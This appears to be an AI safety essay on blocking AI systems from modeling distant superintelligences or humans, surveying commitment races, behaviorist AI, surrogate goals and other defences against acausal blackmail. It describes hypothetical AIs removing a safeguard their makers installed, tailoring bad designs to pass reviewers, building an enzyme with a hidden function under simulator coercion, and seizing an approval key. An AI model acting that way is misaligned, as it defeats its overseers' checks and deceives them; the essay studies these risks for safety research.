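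In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes the same trouble among AIs that choose purely by the consequences they expect. Such an AI gives in to credible threats, and makes threats when it expects them to work. Each one therefore gains by binding itself before it learns what the others have bound themselves to do. "Before" refers to the order in which an agent learns and chooses, so a mind can lose the race to another that lives a million years later. In one example, two AIs each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they disagree slightly about what division is fair. When they meet many years later, neither can back down, and they go to war. Kokotajlo worries that AIs will bind themselves before they are wise enough to do it well, though he wasn't certain the problem was big.

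A task AI could benefit from not knowing what other minds have committed to, even if it makes no commitments of its own. It has nothing to bargain for, since its operators want an enzyme, not a share of a distant civilization's resources. An exclusion could also be temporary, giving people time to decide how a later AI should bargain.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an AI should simply not model the other party until it has committed itself. According to the post, there is no need to hurry, because the main deadline is the moment when the AI looks at what the other has done. Two minds might, for example, each commit to taking 51% of a pie without looking. Each then destroys whatever the other has taken beyond 49%, plus half a point more for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. If x is what each ends up with,

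x = 49 − ½(51 − x), which gives x = 47.

The overlap wastes 6% of the pie. Larger overlaps waste more, and if both minds demand 60% under the same kind of rule, each ends up with 20%. The post's author expected superintelligences to guess well enough to avoid this.

Within a day, the author had lowered their estimate of the solution's chance of working to 75%, because an AI deciding what to commit to might accidentally imagine the other party accurately enough to be influenced by it. This is the leakage problem again, and it affects any exclusion.

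Three days later, the author described a flaw that might be fatal. Suppose some minds have made themselves immovable and issue ultimatums. An AI that is about to commit could add an exception to its policy and yield to any such mind that became immovable before learning about the exception. The AI seems to gain by adding it, because it avoids a damaging fight and can't encourage any mind to become immovable, since it excludes those that knew about it. But if everyone adds the exception, minds that became immovable without thinking about it win after all, and the race starts again.

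A commenter had argued that refusing ultimatums can still discourage them, because it punishes the earlier decision to become immovable. The author came to think this might be right, since even a simple mind may be able to imagine parts of a complex one's reasoning. The author was less sure than before that such races end fairly, but still thought the pie rule could keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

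The exception matters to an AI that plans to look at the other party eventually. If the exclusion were permanent, the enzyme designer would never learn that it faced an immovable mind, so it would have no reason to yield. A mind that punishes everyone who fails to comply, including those who never heard the demand, could still harm it.

### An AI that finds the block

*For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that a well-meaning AI would remove the exclusion even if it correctly guessed who had installed it. The AI in the story is meant for a single task, such as making two strawberries that are identical down to the level of cells. The argument has six steps:

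1. The AI improves itself until it is slightly smarter than its makers, who can no longer foresee or control its thinking in detail.
2. It cares about people, but it is not human and can't take their nature on trust as people do with one another. It has to check who its makers really are.
3. When it tries to think about distant superintelligences in relation to its values, it notices that something stops it.
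4. By all appearances, its makers put the block there to protect it from hostile minds.
5. But a distant mind that had already taken control of the AI might have installed the same block and be posing as its makers.
6. The AI owes it to the people it cares about to rule this out, so it works until it has removed the block.

After that, the AI has to develop its own defenses against distant minds, and the work its makers put into the exclusion is wasted. The post's author concedes that this is a single scenario open to many valid objections, but suspects that exclusions in general are metastable, meaning they last only until something disturbs them enough.

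If the AI expected its makers to install a block, finding one is only weak evidence that a hostile impostor controls it. Suppose the AI initially thinks there is a 0.1% chance that an impostor controls it, and that an impostor would certainly use a block. Finding a block raises that chance to only about 0.11% if the AI thinks real makers would use one 90% of the time, but to about 9% if it thinks they would do so 1% of the time. Designers should therefore tell the AI about the exclusion and explain why it exists. An impostor could forge the explanation, but reading it should not make the AI more suspicious if the AI would expect the same explanation whether or not an impostor controlled it.

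Removing the block might not tell the AI whether an impostor installed it, because an impostor who controls the AI's surroundings also controls much of what the AI would find when it investigated. And if the AI's real makers installed the block, removing it exposes the AI to the minds it is worried about. If the AI thinks there is a 0.1% chance that an impostor installed the block, removing it makes sense only if the benefit of exposing an impostor is about a thousand times the harm of removing a genuine safeguard. An AI that thinks the fate of humanity is at stake might believe the benefit is that large, but the same stakes also increase the harm.

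Whether a task AI has a duty to investigate depends on its goals. The post initially requires very little of the AI's values, perhaps only that it complete its task and leave humanity alone. Such an AI needs to know whom its actions could hurt, but not who built it. The duty makes more sense for an AI that tries to do what its programmers meant, because it can't do that without knowing who they are. Even then, it could report the block to its operators and ask about it. If it believes they probably installed the block for good reasons, its duty to them is arguably to leave the block alone.

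The AI in the story is also very curious. A science fiction story is enough to make it doubt its makers, and it keeps going when its thoughts stall. According to the post, even a limited superintelligence will almost inevitably think about distant superintelligences. A task AI that stops once it has an adequate enzyme has much less reason to think about them, though it might still investigate a block that interrupted its work, as the AI in Soares's story began to do.

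Finally, the argument applies only to an AI that can change itself. Developers can prevent this by denying it access to its own parameters and training process. An AI that improves itself until its developers can't follow its thinking is already a poor fit for the cautious designs Yudkowsky had in mind. The restriction becomes harder to maintain if developers let the AI write its own training code or design its successor, because it could then leave the exclusion out without having to remove it.

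The argument therefore applies strongly to a self-improving AI with an open-ended concern for humanity, but much less to a bounded AI that knows about the exclusion and can't rewrite itself. The post favors an aligned "logical immune system" that would let the AI think about distant minds safely, although its author has no idea how to build one. The AI could examine such a system without having to switch it off, which would at least avoid one problem with a block.

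### Wanting not to know

Arbital's remedy is an AI that doesn't want to model the excluded subject. In 2015 Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had investigated how to build one, and no method published since appears to do so. Work on commitment races explains why some agents might choose not to look at others for a while, but not how to give an AI a lasting preference against modeling a subject. Methods that remove knowledge from trained networks are meant to stop people from restoring it. Researchers have tested these methods by having people train the networks further, but not against an AI that wants the knowledge back.

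There is also evidence of pressure against keeping the exclusion. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* finds that agents in severe conflict can expect to benefit substantially from refining their own values, even in games where ordinary information can hurt them. An exclusion could permit this kind of reflection, since it is about the agent itself. But an AI that keeps reconsidering its values might also reconsider whether it wants to remain ignorant of the excluded topics.

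The most direct approach would be to make the AI dislike the thought itself. Good's theorem would then no longer count against the exclusion, because thinking about distant minds would carry a loss. If each such thought counted as a loss of 1 unit, the AI would not accept that to gain information worth 0.001. It would also refuse to remove the preference, much as Gandhi refuses the pill, because it could foresee that its future self would then have the thoughts it now wants to avoid.

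It is hard to specify whose thoughts the AI should care about. If it dislikes only its own thoughts about aliens, it could write a separate program to think about them and read the answer. An AI that dislikes such thoughts wherever they occur has a reason to interfere with astronomers and novelists. The preference would have to cover the AI's own computations and any that it causes, but not those of people who work on the subject independently. It would also have to be limited in strength, because an AI that wanted to be completely certain of never having such a thought might go to extreme lengths to check itself.

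## What an AI loses by not modeling other minds

How much an AI loses by not modeling other minds depends mainly on which minds the exclusion covers. Yudkowsky considered both a narrow exclusion, which covers only distant superintelligences, and a broad one, which covers all minds, including those of the people who run the laboratory and perhaps the AI's own. The enzyme designer can do its chemistry without thinking about distant superintelligences. The broad exclusion would limit it much more, because people give it its orders, write the papers it reads and use whatever it makes.

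### An AI that understands materials but not people

The behaviorist AI is the broad version. Arbital lists five aims for it:

- avoiding mindcrime when the AI models humans
- not modeling distant superintelligences or alien civilizations
- not manipulating the programmers
- avoiding mindcrime in the AI's other internal processes
- making self-improvement somewhat harder to reach

The last aim makes sense because an AI is also a mind, and an AI that can't model its own thinking in detail will have trouble redesigning it. Only one of the five aims concerns distant minds, so a developer worried only about acausal blackmail would also be giving up some of the AI's abilities for the sake of the other four protections.

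Arbital's two designs for such an AI also have different limitations. The design that hands problems about minds to approved models can still improve itself and take up new subjects, and it loses accuracy only where minds are involved. The design that runs on known algorithms cannot improve itself.

Either AI could still be extremely good with material objects and technology. Arbital expects this to be enough for some "pivotal" achievements, large enough to change how the arrival of advanced AI turns out. But it calls the restriction very severe, because it rules out the obvious ways for an AI to learn what its users want. If the enzyme designer may not model the chemist, it can't work out what the chemist meant by "safe to handle". Somebody has to write down the permitted toxicity, the working temperature and the cost, and the AI will ignore whatever they forget. The restriction does have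 one benefit, which is that an AI that never tries to infer its programmers' intentions has no beliefs about them that environment coercion could change.

Paul Christiano made two objections in the comments. One was that it would be shocking if people accepted such a "massive efficacy hit" for the sake of safety. He thought this would happen only if every reasonable approach to controlling AI had failed and either the world was very well coordinated or a very well-coordinated group had taken it over. The objection barely applies to the narrow exclusion, which reduces a task AI's usefulness so little that nobody would need to coordinate. It is a strong objection to the broad exclusion, because a company might well build a materials specialist that knows nothing about people, but it and its rivals would keep selling their general models.

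His other objection, the "super scary bug" mentioned earlier, was that an AI must have a deeper fault if it is safe only until it thinks about people.

### The case for leaving people out

Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a fuller case for building AIs that don't model people in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). By "human models" they mainly meant models of what people approve of, say they want, or choose, which many safety proposals rely on. They also included models of how people think.

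Their main argument is that audits are less reliable when an AI models people. Suppose a city asks an advanced AI to design its mass transit system. The operators first test the AI on invented data for a fake city, then on data for a much stranger one. Each time, the design looks sensible and comes with metrics and supporting arguments. Whether the operators should now trust the AI with the real city depends partly on whether it models people. If it doesn't, the fact that its designs look good is fairly strong evidence that they are good. But an AI that models people may have learned what reviewers like, so the review is no longer an independent check.

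Some invented numbers illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose half of the AI's designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An approved design is then good 90% of the time. If the AI knows the reviewers well enough to present its bad designs in a form that passes 80% of the time, an approved design is good only about 53% of the time. The approval rate also rises from 50% to 85%, so the operators would probably conclude that the AI had improved.

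Leaving out human models doesn't completely remove the risk that an AI will fool its reviewers. When a design fails the audit, the operators will debug the AI and try again, and over many rounds this favors versions that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this selection pressure weaker because it acts once per version of the system, whereas an AI that models its reviewers can use that model on every design.

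They also argue that ordinary software bugs are worse in an AI that knows about people. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of the AI's goal, an AI meant to solve puzzles avoids solving them, while one meant to satisfy human preferences works to frustrate them. A small design error could also lead an AI with a good psychological model of its operators to manipulate them. And if an AI accurately represents our values and cares about them, others can try to coerce it by threatening what we value. Acausal blackmail could work this way, but a distant mind that threatens to torment people can't coerce an AI that cares only about how fast an enzyme works in its own laboratory. A broad exclusion could therefore block the threat even if the AI somehow modeled the mind behind it.

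Two further risks, mindcrime and the appearance of an unplanned agent inside the AI, depend on the AI simulating something like a person. The second can arise because predicting someone who reasons toward goals can turn into a search through possible reasoners of that kind. Kumar and Garrabrant think human models raise this second risk only a little.

This partly answers Christiano, because none of it requires a fault that appears only when the AI thinks about people. A factory keeps solvents away from its furnace even when the furnace works properly. But the distance won't protect the operators for long if they have no other working safeguards, and according to Arbital, a behaviorist AI would still need most of the other safety work.

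Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge several difficulties. They don't know how a system that can prove theorems or assemble objects atom by atom, but knows nothing of human values, would lead to a good future. Even abstract tasks reveal something about people, since a set of puzzles contains information about its designer. Written specifications tend to omit things we care about, and nobody knows how to automate filling in the gaps without modeling the people who wrote them. Some work may also go best when an AI reproduces parts of human thinking, and those parts may bring human preferences with them. Their transit example raises the same difficulty because passengers are people, but traffic engineers often treat passengers as flows between stops, which is the kind of restricted model class a behaviorist AI would need.

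### What oversight teaches an AI about people

In February 2021, Garrabrant debated the idea with Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind. By then Garrabrant cared most about whether people could check what an AI was thinking about. He thought researchers might learn, with perhaps twenty years of work, to tell an AI that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people. But he saw no hope of telling an AI that models people for legitimate reasons from one that models them to manipulate them. If the AI may not model people at all, inspectors only have to detect whether it is thinking about them.

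Shah agreed that this line is easier to draw, though he was more hopeful about drawing the harder one. He preferred to treat modeling people as a matter of degree, and argued that how much an AI does it depends mostly on its task. An AI that sells things, unlike one that does physics, has to know about people however its developers train it.

Garrabrant then pointed out that feedback on an AI's reasoning can also teach it about the people giving the feedback, which Shah had not fully appreciated. In many safety proposals, people judge how an AI reaches its answers as well as the answers themselves. If chemists mark steps in the enzyme designer's reasoning as sensible or suspicious, it learns what chemists find sensible or suspicious, even though every question was about proteins. Shah guessed that this feedback might multiply what a physics AI learns about people by ten, a figure he said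 he had made up. For an AI in sales or marketing, it might add 1%.

Developers can avoid the problem by grading only results, such as whether the enzyme digests the plastic, but the AI must then work out its own way of reasoning, which people may not be able to follow. A broad exclusion therefore makes it harder to use one of the main ways of keeping an AI's thinking understandable. The narrow exclusion doesn't create this conflict, because people can comment on the AI's chemistry without teaching it anything about aliens.

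Shah also thought that an AI without human models would be safer when its abilities were somewhat above human level, but more frightening when they were far above it, because a system that seeks more resources would benefit from learning about the people who hold them and could learn very quickly. This concern applies less to a task AI that stops when it has an adequate enzyme. Shah would not put resources into the approach, although he favored steering AI toward physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. Garrabrant wanted people to study the approach because he wasn't satisfied with any of the alternatives, but he didn't say it would probably work.

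Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, had outlined a similar design, called STEM AI, in 2020. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use tools that inspect its internal activity to make sure it reasons about nothing else. Hubinger thought that work such as protein folding could bring economic gains larger than those from any other kind of advanced AI, in which case developers might accept the restriction.

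He also saw two serious gaps. A model that considers only its own problems could still create another model that considers the outside world. And a STEM AI can't help with alignment research, because aligning an AI with people involves thinking about people. A STEM AI might therefore produce technology that makes dangerous AI easier to build without improving our understanding of how to control such AI. An AI with only the narrow exclusion could help with nearly all alignment research, except work on distant minds.

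### Whether a language model can do without other minds

Filtering a field such as virology out of a language model's training data barely affects its performance in other subjects, but a filter that removed everything about people would remove most English text. Some experiments suggest that knowledge of minds is also hard to separate from the ability to understand language.

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested 48 models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. They also tested whether the models understood what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as when "it's cold in here" is a request to shut the window. Models that did well on one kind of question tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.68. A model's theory-of-mind score also predicted its grasp of implied meaning better than its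 general language score did. Based on these results and evidence from the models' internal activity, the researchers consider it plausible, but far from settled, that the two abilities share mechanisms. If they do, an AI that lost theory of mind would also become worse at following instructions, which would be a serious problem for a task AI.

Altering a model's parameters directly gives a less clear result. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for the parameters that matter most for theory-of-mind questions and altered them, sparing those most important for predicting ordinary text. Changing as little as 0.001% of a model's parameters made it worse at theory of mind. The average score of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, fell from 62% to 49%. Most of the models also did worse on a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning.

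But the altered parameters also affect how a model tracks the position of words in a text. The test questions were short stories about who saw which object and where it was, so the change may have impaired reading in general rather than reasoning about minds specifically. Jamba, a model that tracks position differently, did slightly better after the change. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a distinct part of the network handles reasoning about minds, and fairly good evidence that trying to remove that reasoning can damage other abilities.

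### Four kinds of work

The price of either exclusion varies a great deal with the job.

| Task | Cost of excluding distant superintelligences | Cost of excluding all minds |
|---|---|---|
| Materials design | None | People must write out every requirement |
| Theorem proving | Almost none | Small for formal proofs, larger for choosing what to prove |
| Cyber defense | Small, if the AI may still model rival AIs on Earth | Large wherever attackers deceive people or choose among targets |
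| Negotiation | None in ordinary deals | Most of the job |

In materials design, a behaviorist AI may miss requirements that nobody thinks to state. A chemist who wants an enzyme to break down plastic can specify the type of plastic, the temperature and the permitted toxicity, and a laboratory can test whether the enzyme meets those requirements. The AI might deliver an enzyme that meets them all but smells so bad that no recycling plant will use it. It would also read scientific papers naively, since judging a surprising result includes asking whether the researchers had reason to exaggerate. Simple statistics on how often each method's results hold up would replace some of that judgment.

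Theorem proving suits a broad exclusion best. A computer program can check a formal proof, so the audit doesn't depend on human judgment and the AI gains nothing by knowing what reviewers like. The AI would be less useful for deciding which theorems are interesting, or for turning a mathematician's rough idea into a precise statement. Some mathematics is also about agents. Shah thought that a ban of this kind should probably cover reasoning about agents in general, which would remove much of game theory. The narrow exclusion still allows game theory, unless designers also try to ban general results, such as Payor's Lemma, that an AI could apply to a distant mind.

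In cyber defense, how much an AI loses by not modeling attackers depends largely on whether it can fix every weak point. Suppose a network has ten weak points and the AI can watch only two. If it knows nothing about the attacker, it catches one attack in five. If a model of the attacker gives a 70% chance that the attack will come at one of two particular points, the AI can watch those and catch seven in ten. An AI that can repair all ten weak points doesn't need to know who is attacking. But repairing software doesn't stop an employee from believing an email that seems to come from the head of finance, and to judge how convincing such an email is, the AI has to predict what the employee will think.

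An AI that doesn't model other minds loses the most in negotiation. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to bargain on a user's behalf in six settings, including haggling over second-hand goods and arranging meetings. It scored 0.627 on average, against 0.613 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2. The researchers also taught models to write down what the other side seemed to want, choose an action, and then predict the other side's next move. This produced better deals in every negotiation setting than teaching the actions alone.

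Predicting the other side's next move was associated with better results, but inferring what the other side wanted was not. This is mildly encouraging for a behaviorist AI, which might be allowed to predict the next offer from earlier offers without modeling any beliefs or wishes. Still, a language model's forecast may depend on a richer model of the other side than the one it writes down.

A worked example shows what a crude model can save. Suppose a machine part is worth $100 to the buyer, and the seller's lowest acceptable price is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. A buyer that makes a single offer of p dollars gains, on average,

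(100 − p) × p/100.

The best offer is $50, which gains $25 on average. A buyer that could work out each seller's lowest price would offer exactly that price and gain $50 on average. In this case, a buyer that knows only how sellers behave as a group still gets half of that gain.

### What today's models already know

The leading models have neither exclusion. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, developers built the current generation of AI by training on "the entirety of the human internet". That includes the Arbital pages and the forum arguments about blackmail by distant minds, so the training text very probably describes the thoughts Yudkowsky wanted an AI never to have. Claude Mythos 5 has already recalled the published answer to a blackmail problem from decision theory.

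A broad exclusion would probably have to start with a different kind of training. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. Ineffable Intelligence, a London company founded by the former DeepMind researcher David Silver, is attempting something similar for other reasons. Its AI is supposed to learn by trial and error from rewards, without human data, and Sequoia hopes this will let it surpass human knowledge. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation.

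Investors will evidently pay for an AI that doesn't start from human text, but they expect it to be more capable as a result, so they aren't accepting the loss of usefulness that Christiano had in mind. Such an AI might also learn about minds anyway. Sequoia hopes that it will rediscover language, which is of little use without someone to talk to. Three of the company's new cofounders worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a system that beat the best human players at the strategy game StarCraft II. Training on games like that rewards an AI for predicting its opponents well.

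### Whether an AI ought to consider other civilizations

Bostrom takes nearly the opposite view to Yudkowsky's on distant minds. In a draft paper, *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024), he argues that an advanced AI should pay attention to them:

1. Very powerful beings probably exist somewhere. The universe may be infinite, there may be many universes, or we may be living in a simulation that somebody runs. He calls these beings the cosmic host and allows that they could include gods.
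2. They may have norms, as clubs and countries do.
3. We would have both moral and self-interested reasons to respect those norms. Bostrom compares us to a traveler sharing a sleeping compartment with people who have all asked to keep the window open.
4. We should therefore make any superintelligence we build a good cosmic citizen, which cooperates with the others and doesn't insist on having its own way.

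Critch also expects distant civilizations to share norms, though he doubts that AIs would follow them unprompted. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be much better than we are at working out what the norms require, but excluding the topic would prevent it from trying.

The host would influence us in much the same way as acausal blackmail does. It would act in the places it controls according to how it expects others to behave elsewhere, and the others would take this into account when deciding what to do. An AI that can't model distant minds is therefore unaffected by their norms as well as their threats. For someone who thinks the host is probably benevolent, that is a real loss.

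This loss matters less for a task AI than for a sovereign. Bostrom's good citizen grows in power until it is technologically mature, which the enzyme designer is not supposed to do. People choose its jobs and can consider for it whether another civilization would object to a plastic-eating enzyme. Bostrom suggests keeping our options open until we know more. But he warns that the host might already care what we do, particularly whether we are steering toward a future that would respect its norms. He also suspects it would dislike delays that raise the chance we never build superintelligence. A temporary exclusion on one bounded system need not cause such a delay.

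His argument is much stronger if the operators ask the task AI to help design a sovereign. They might want that sovereign to be a good cosmic citizen, and an AI barred from thinking about other civilizations could not help them with that part of the design.

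## Letting the AI think the thought but making it harmless

An AI that could think about other civilizations safely could help design a sovereign, and nobody would have to draw a boundary around the subject. The rules that developers publish for today's models are mainly about conduct. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) describes the Spec as setting out how the company wants its models to behave. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 explains how its model Claude should act and why, with firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, adds that the Spec also covers how a model should think, but the guidance OpenAI describes is about using good judgment, not avoiding subjects.

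Researchers have proposed six kinds of design that might protect an AI that had come to believe a distant mind was its programmer. Good conduct alone would not protect it. Each design targets a different step between the thought and the damage.

### Refusing a threat or redirecting it

A blackmailer gains nothing by threatening an AI that it expects to refuse. But Tobias Baumann warns in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) that threateners may punish AIs that adopt a policy of refusing, to discourage other AIs from adopting it. The punishment would target whatever the AI cares about most.

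Baumann's alternative is to give the AI a surrogate goal, one added only to attract threats. Suppose Alice fears that someone will threaten to kill her for money. She makes herself care as much about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across as she does about staying alive. If the plan works, an extortionist threatens to make the sphere instead of killing her, and if she refuses to pay and he carries out the threat, nobody dies. According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a reading list from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Caspar Oesterheld had proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, and Yudkowsky arrived at a similar idea independently.

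Suppose an AI gives in to one threat in five, at a cost of 10 units, and blackmailers carry out half of the threats it refuses, at a cost of 30. The average threat then costs

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 30 = 14 units.

If blackmailers always target the surrogate goal, the loss to everything else falls to 2 units, which is the loss from giving in. But in Arbital's example, giving in is the catastrophe, because the paperclip maximizer wants the AI to rewrite its goals and deceive its programmers. A surrogate goal would spare the maximizer's hostages, but the AI would be as likely to surrender as before. A surrogate goal is therefore more useful as a backup to refusal. Baumann suggests installing it first, so that it also diverts any punishment for refusing.

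The blackmailer has to believe that the AI really has the surrogate goal. A distant mind may be easier to convince than a human, because a mind that can predict whether the AI would give in can presumably also see what the AI cares about. Making the two kinds of threat equally attractive to the blackmailer is harder. Better mining could make platinum spheres cheap, for example, and Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018) points out that neither side may know how the two threats compare. An AI that designs enzymes is unlikely to know the price of platinum in another universe.

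Yudkowsky rejected the idea because the AI would not keep the surrogate goal. Once it cares about platinum spheres, it has a reason to protect them with another surrogate, or to delete the goal so that nobody can threaten it. Baumann answers that the AI could also care about keeping its goals as they are, or could follow a decision theory that chooses a complete policy in advance. In the second case, it would take threats against the spheres seriously without changing its goals.

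Oesterheld and colleagues tested surrogate goals in language models with 101 scenarios. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a directory listing, or it will spend money on spreading rumors about him. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The model was supposed to give in equally often to both threats. Explaining this in a prompt worked poorly. Training the model on examples worked best, and a procedure with three separate prompts came close:

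1. Detect whether someone is threatening to burn money.
2. If so, rewrite the threat as the ordinary one it replaces.
3. Decide how to respond to the rewritten threat, with no mention of surrogate goals.

The last prompt is separate because a model might not give in if told that only money would burn. The researchers also tried 1,216 situations in which money might burn for other reasons, such as a bush fire. The three-prompt procedure changed the models' choices in these situations by at most 1% to 5%, depending on the model, while training changed them by about 9%.

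These were older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and their only choices were to give in or not. Until the prompt told them otherwise, even strong models often gave in as readily to pointless threats, such as baking pineapple pizzas, as to real ones. This is discouraging for any design that relies on an AI to recognize threats. The rewriting step would also be harder with a distant mind, because the AI would have to imagine both the ordinary threat and the surrogate one.

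### Giving no weight to some worlds

Stuart Armstrong, who proposed the oracle that cares only about worlds where nobody reads its message, designed a similar barrier against deals with distant minds. In *Acausal trade barriers*, two agents can't communicate but reason identically. Clippy values paperclips and can make either one paperclip or ten staples. Stapley values staples and can make either one staple or ten paperclips. Because they will both choose the same way, each makes ten for the other, and both end up with ten of what they value instead of one.

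To break the deal, Armstrong changes what they value. Let p be the number of paperclips and X the almost certain event that turns Clippy on. Clippy now values

p′ = p − E(p | not X),

which is the number of paperclips minus the number to expect if Clippy had never been turned on. Stapley can't tell whether Clippy is running, so it would make its ten paperclips either way. Cooperation is now worth 10 − 10 = 0 to Clippy, and making its own paperclip is worth 1 − 0 = 1, so Clippy stops cooperating. The same subtraction cancels a threat. If a distant mind would punish a refusal whether or not anyone had turned the enzyme designer on, the punishment appears in both terms and drops out. The cost of surrendering does not, so the AI refuses.

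Commenters pointed out that the barrier doesn't work against a mind that can check whether the AI exists, and that an AI that values only its own contribution might replace other paperclip makers with its own agents to get the credit. One reader asked how the barrier differs from causal decision theory, which already ignores distant minds. The reply was that an AI with causal decision theory might not keep using it, whereas designers could add the barrier to a more stable theory and choose which deals to block.

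The barrier also fails if the AI is in a simulation, because the simulators themselves turned the AI on. Armstrong's remedy was to make the AI value human flourishing only in a universe that roughly follows the known laws of physics and will last for trillions of years. In a milder version, the AI multiplies the value of each world by a factor r, close to 1 for realistic worlds and much smaller for worlds that look simulated.

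In the earlier choice between an honest enzyme and one with a hidden function, an AI that is 99.9% sure it is a copy builds the honest one if the weight r on simulated worlds is below about 1%. If it expects a thousand times as many copies, r has to be a thousand times smaller. The number of copies is irrelevant only if r is zero.

An AI that gives zero weight to the possibility that its world is simulated would be useless if it were. It would dismiss even a voice coming from every electron as a quantum fluke. But it would also treat a simulated test as real, which would help if its testers had connected it to the internet by mistake. The designers still have to define what counts as simulated, and a simulation that met Armstrong's physical conditions would count as a real world.

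### Limits on stakes and probabilities

In the fictional world of dath ilan, AI designers would limit the numbers that an AI can reason with. Its utilities, the scores it gives to outcomes, would run from 0 to 1, and ordinary outcomes would have to cover most of that range so that nothing could dwarf them. The AI would also have a minimum probability, for instance one in a million. If something less likely than that still seemed important enough to affect a plan, the AI would halt, and its designers would want to know why it couldn't find an adequate plan without considering such an improbable event.

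Both limits work against a threat with enormous stakes and tiny odds. Suppose the AI assigns a one-in-a-billion chance to a distant mind tormenting 10¹⁵ people unless the AI spoils the enzyme. If each victim counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is a million units, and the AI gives in. With bounded utilities, the worst possible outcome counts as 1 unit in total, so the expected harm is one billionth of a unit. The probability is also a thousand times smaller than the floor, so the AI would halt before changing its plan in response to the threat.

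Environment coercion gets past both limits. Rescale the scores for the two enzymes so that the worst is 0 and the best is 1:

| | The AI is the original | The AI is a copy | Expected score at 99.9% sure of being a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest enzyme | 1 | 0.9 | 0.900 |
| Enzyme with the hidden function | 0 | 1 | 0.999 |

The AI builds the altered enzyme. The stakes are ordinary and the deciding probability is close to 1, so it has no reason to halt.

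A probability floor might still help if the AI applied it before counting copies. The AI would then ignore a simulator with a one in a billion chance of existing, however many copies that simulator might run.

The floor's effect also depends on how finely the AI divides the possibilities. An AI could split a 0.1% chance of simulators into 10,000 types, each with a probability of one in ten million, and ignore all of them. But it could ignore real dangers in the same way. If an enzyme poisons one user in ten million, the risk to each user is below the floor, yet the enzyme would poison about a hundred people among a billion users.

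### Relying on a signal instead of its cause

Simulators can change an AI's beliefs about who pressed a switch, but they can't press the real switch or stop people from pressing it. Yudkowsky therefore wanted a direct signal to keep an AI's beliefs from leading to catastrophe. This can work if the AI acts only when it receives the signal. Suppose the enzyme designer may send instructions to the laboratory only while an operator holds down a key. Even if it is convinced that its real programmer is an alien, it sends no instructions while the key is up.

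It works much less well if the signal is the AI's goal. An AI that wants as many approvals as possible has to predict what will earn them, and a simulator can decide what earns them for the copies. In Daniel Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy, an alignment researcher, describes a simulation in which something horrible happens unless the AI replaces itself with a different AI. Filan adds that simulators could threaten disaster for any departure from their instructions. An AI that always obeyed would never find out that the predicted disaster was false. An AI that wanted approvals would also have an ordinary reason to take over the key.

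Even as a condition, the signal protects people only from dangers they can recognize. An operator will hold down the key if the altered enzyme looks fine. The check also slows the work, although a laboratory would probably want one before any dangerous step.

### Asking a person when the hypotheses disagree

Michael Cohen, who had doubted that simulators dominate the universal prior, also worked on a design that tolerates some of them. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an AI that learns to act as a particular person would. It keeps many models of that person and updates their probabilities whenever it sees the person act. Before each action, it gives every option the lowest probability that any of the leading models assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the person.

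Suppose two leading models predict that a chemist will send off an unaltered design, with probabilities of 90% and 80%, and will otherwise hold it back. The AI sends the design 80% of the time, holds it back 10% of the time, and asks the chemist the remaining 10%. If a third leading model contains simulators and predicts with certainty that the chemist will send an altered design, no action has a nonzero probability under all three models, so the AI always asks. If a deceptive model made accurate predictions for years and then a false one, the false prediction would only make the AI ask the chemist, provided that an accurate model was still among the leaders.

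A model counts as leading if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every model ranked above it. If the AI initially gives the correct model a probability of w, that model always remains among the leaders with a probability of at least

1 − α/w.

With w at one in a million and α at one in a billion, this is 99.9%. The AI also asks less often over time. If the person would be sufficiently unlikely to cause some disaster, the AI is unlikely to cause it too, as long as the world responds to an action the same way whoever chooses it.

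These guarantees are loose. The expected sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking, over the AI's whole life, is at most

|A| × (24/w + 12) / α³,

where |A| is the number of possible actions. With two actions and the numbers above, the limit is about 5 × 10³⁴. The AI could ask a question every second for far longer than the age of the universe without exceeding it. It also needs a smaller α if simulators have a large advantage. Kosoy suggests that their hypothesis might be a hundred bits shorter than the true one, which would make it about 10³⁰ times as probable. To keep the truth among the leaders, α would then have to be below about 10⁻³⁰.

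The method did much better in a small test. The AI had about half a million models of a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, each of whom would quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. Over 32,768 steps, roughly 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, the AI asked for help about 487 times. No client quit in 20 runs. But one of the AI's models was exactly right, which the proofs also require. Cohen and colleagues accept that having an exactly right model of a real person is often unrealistic.

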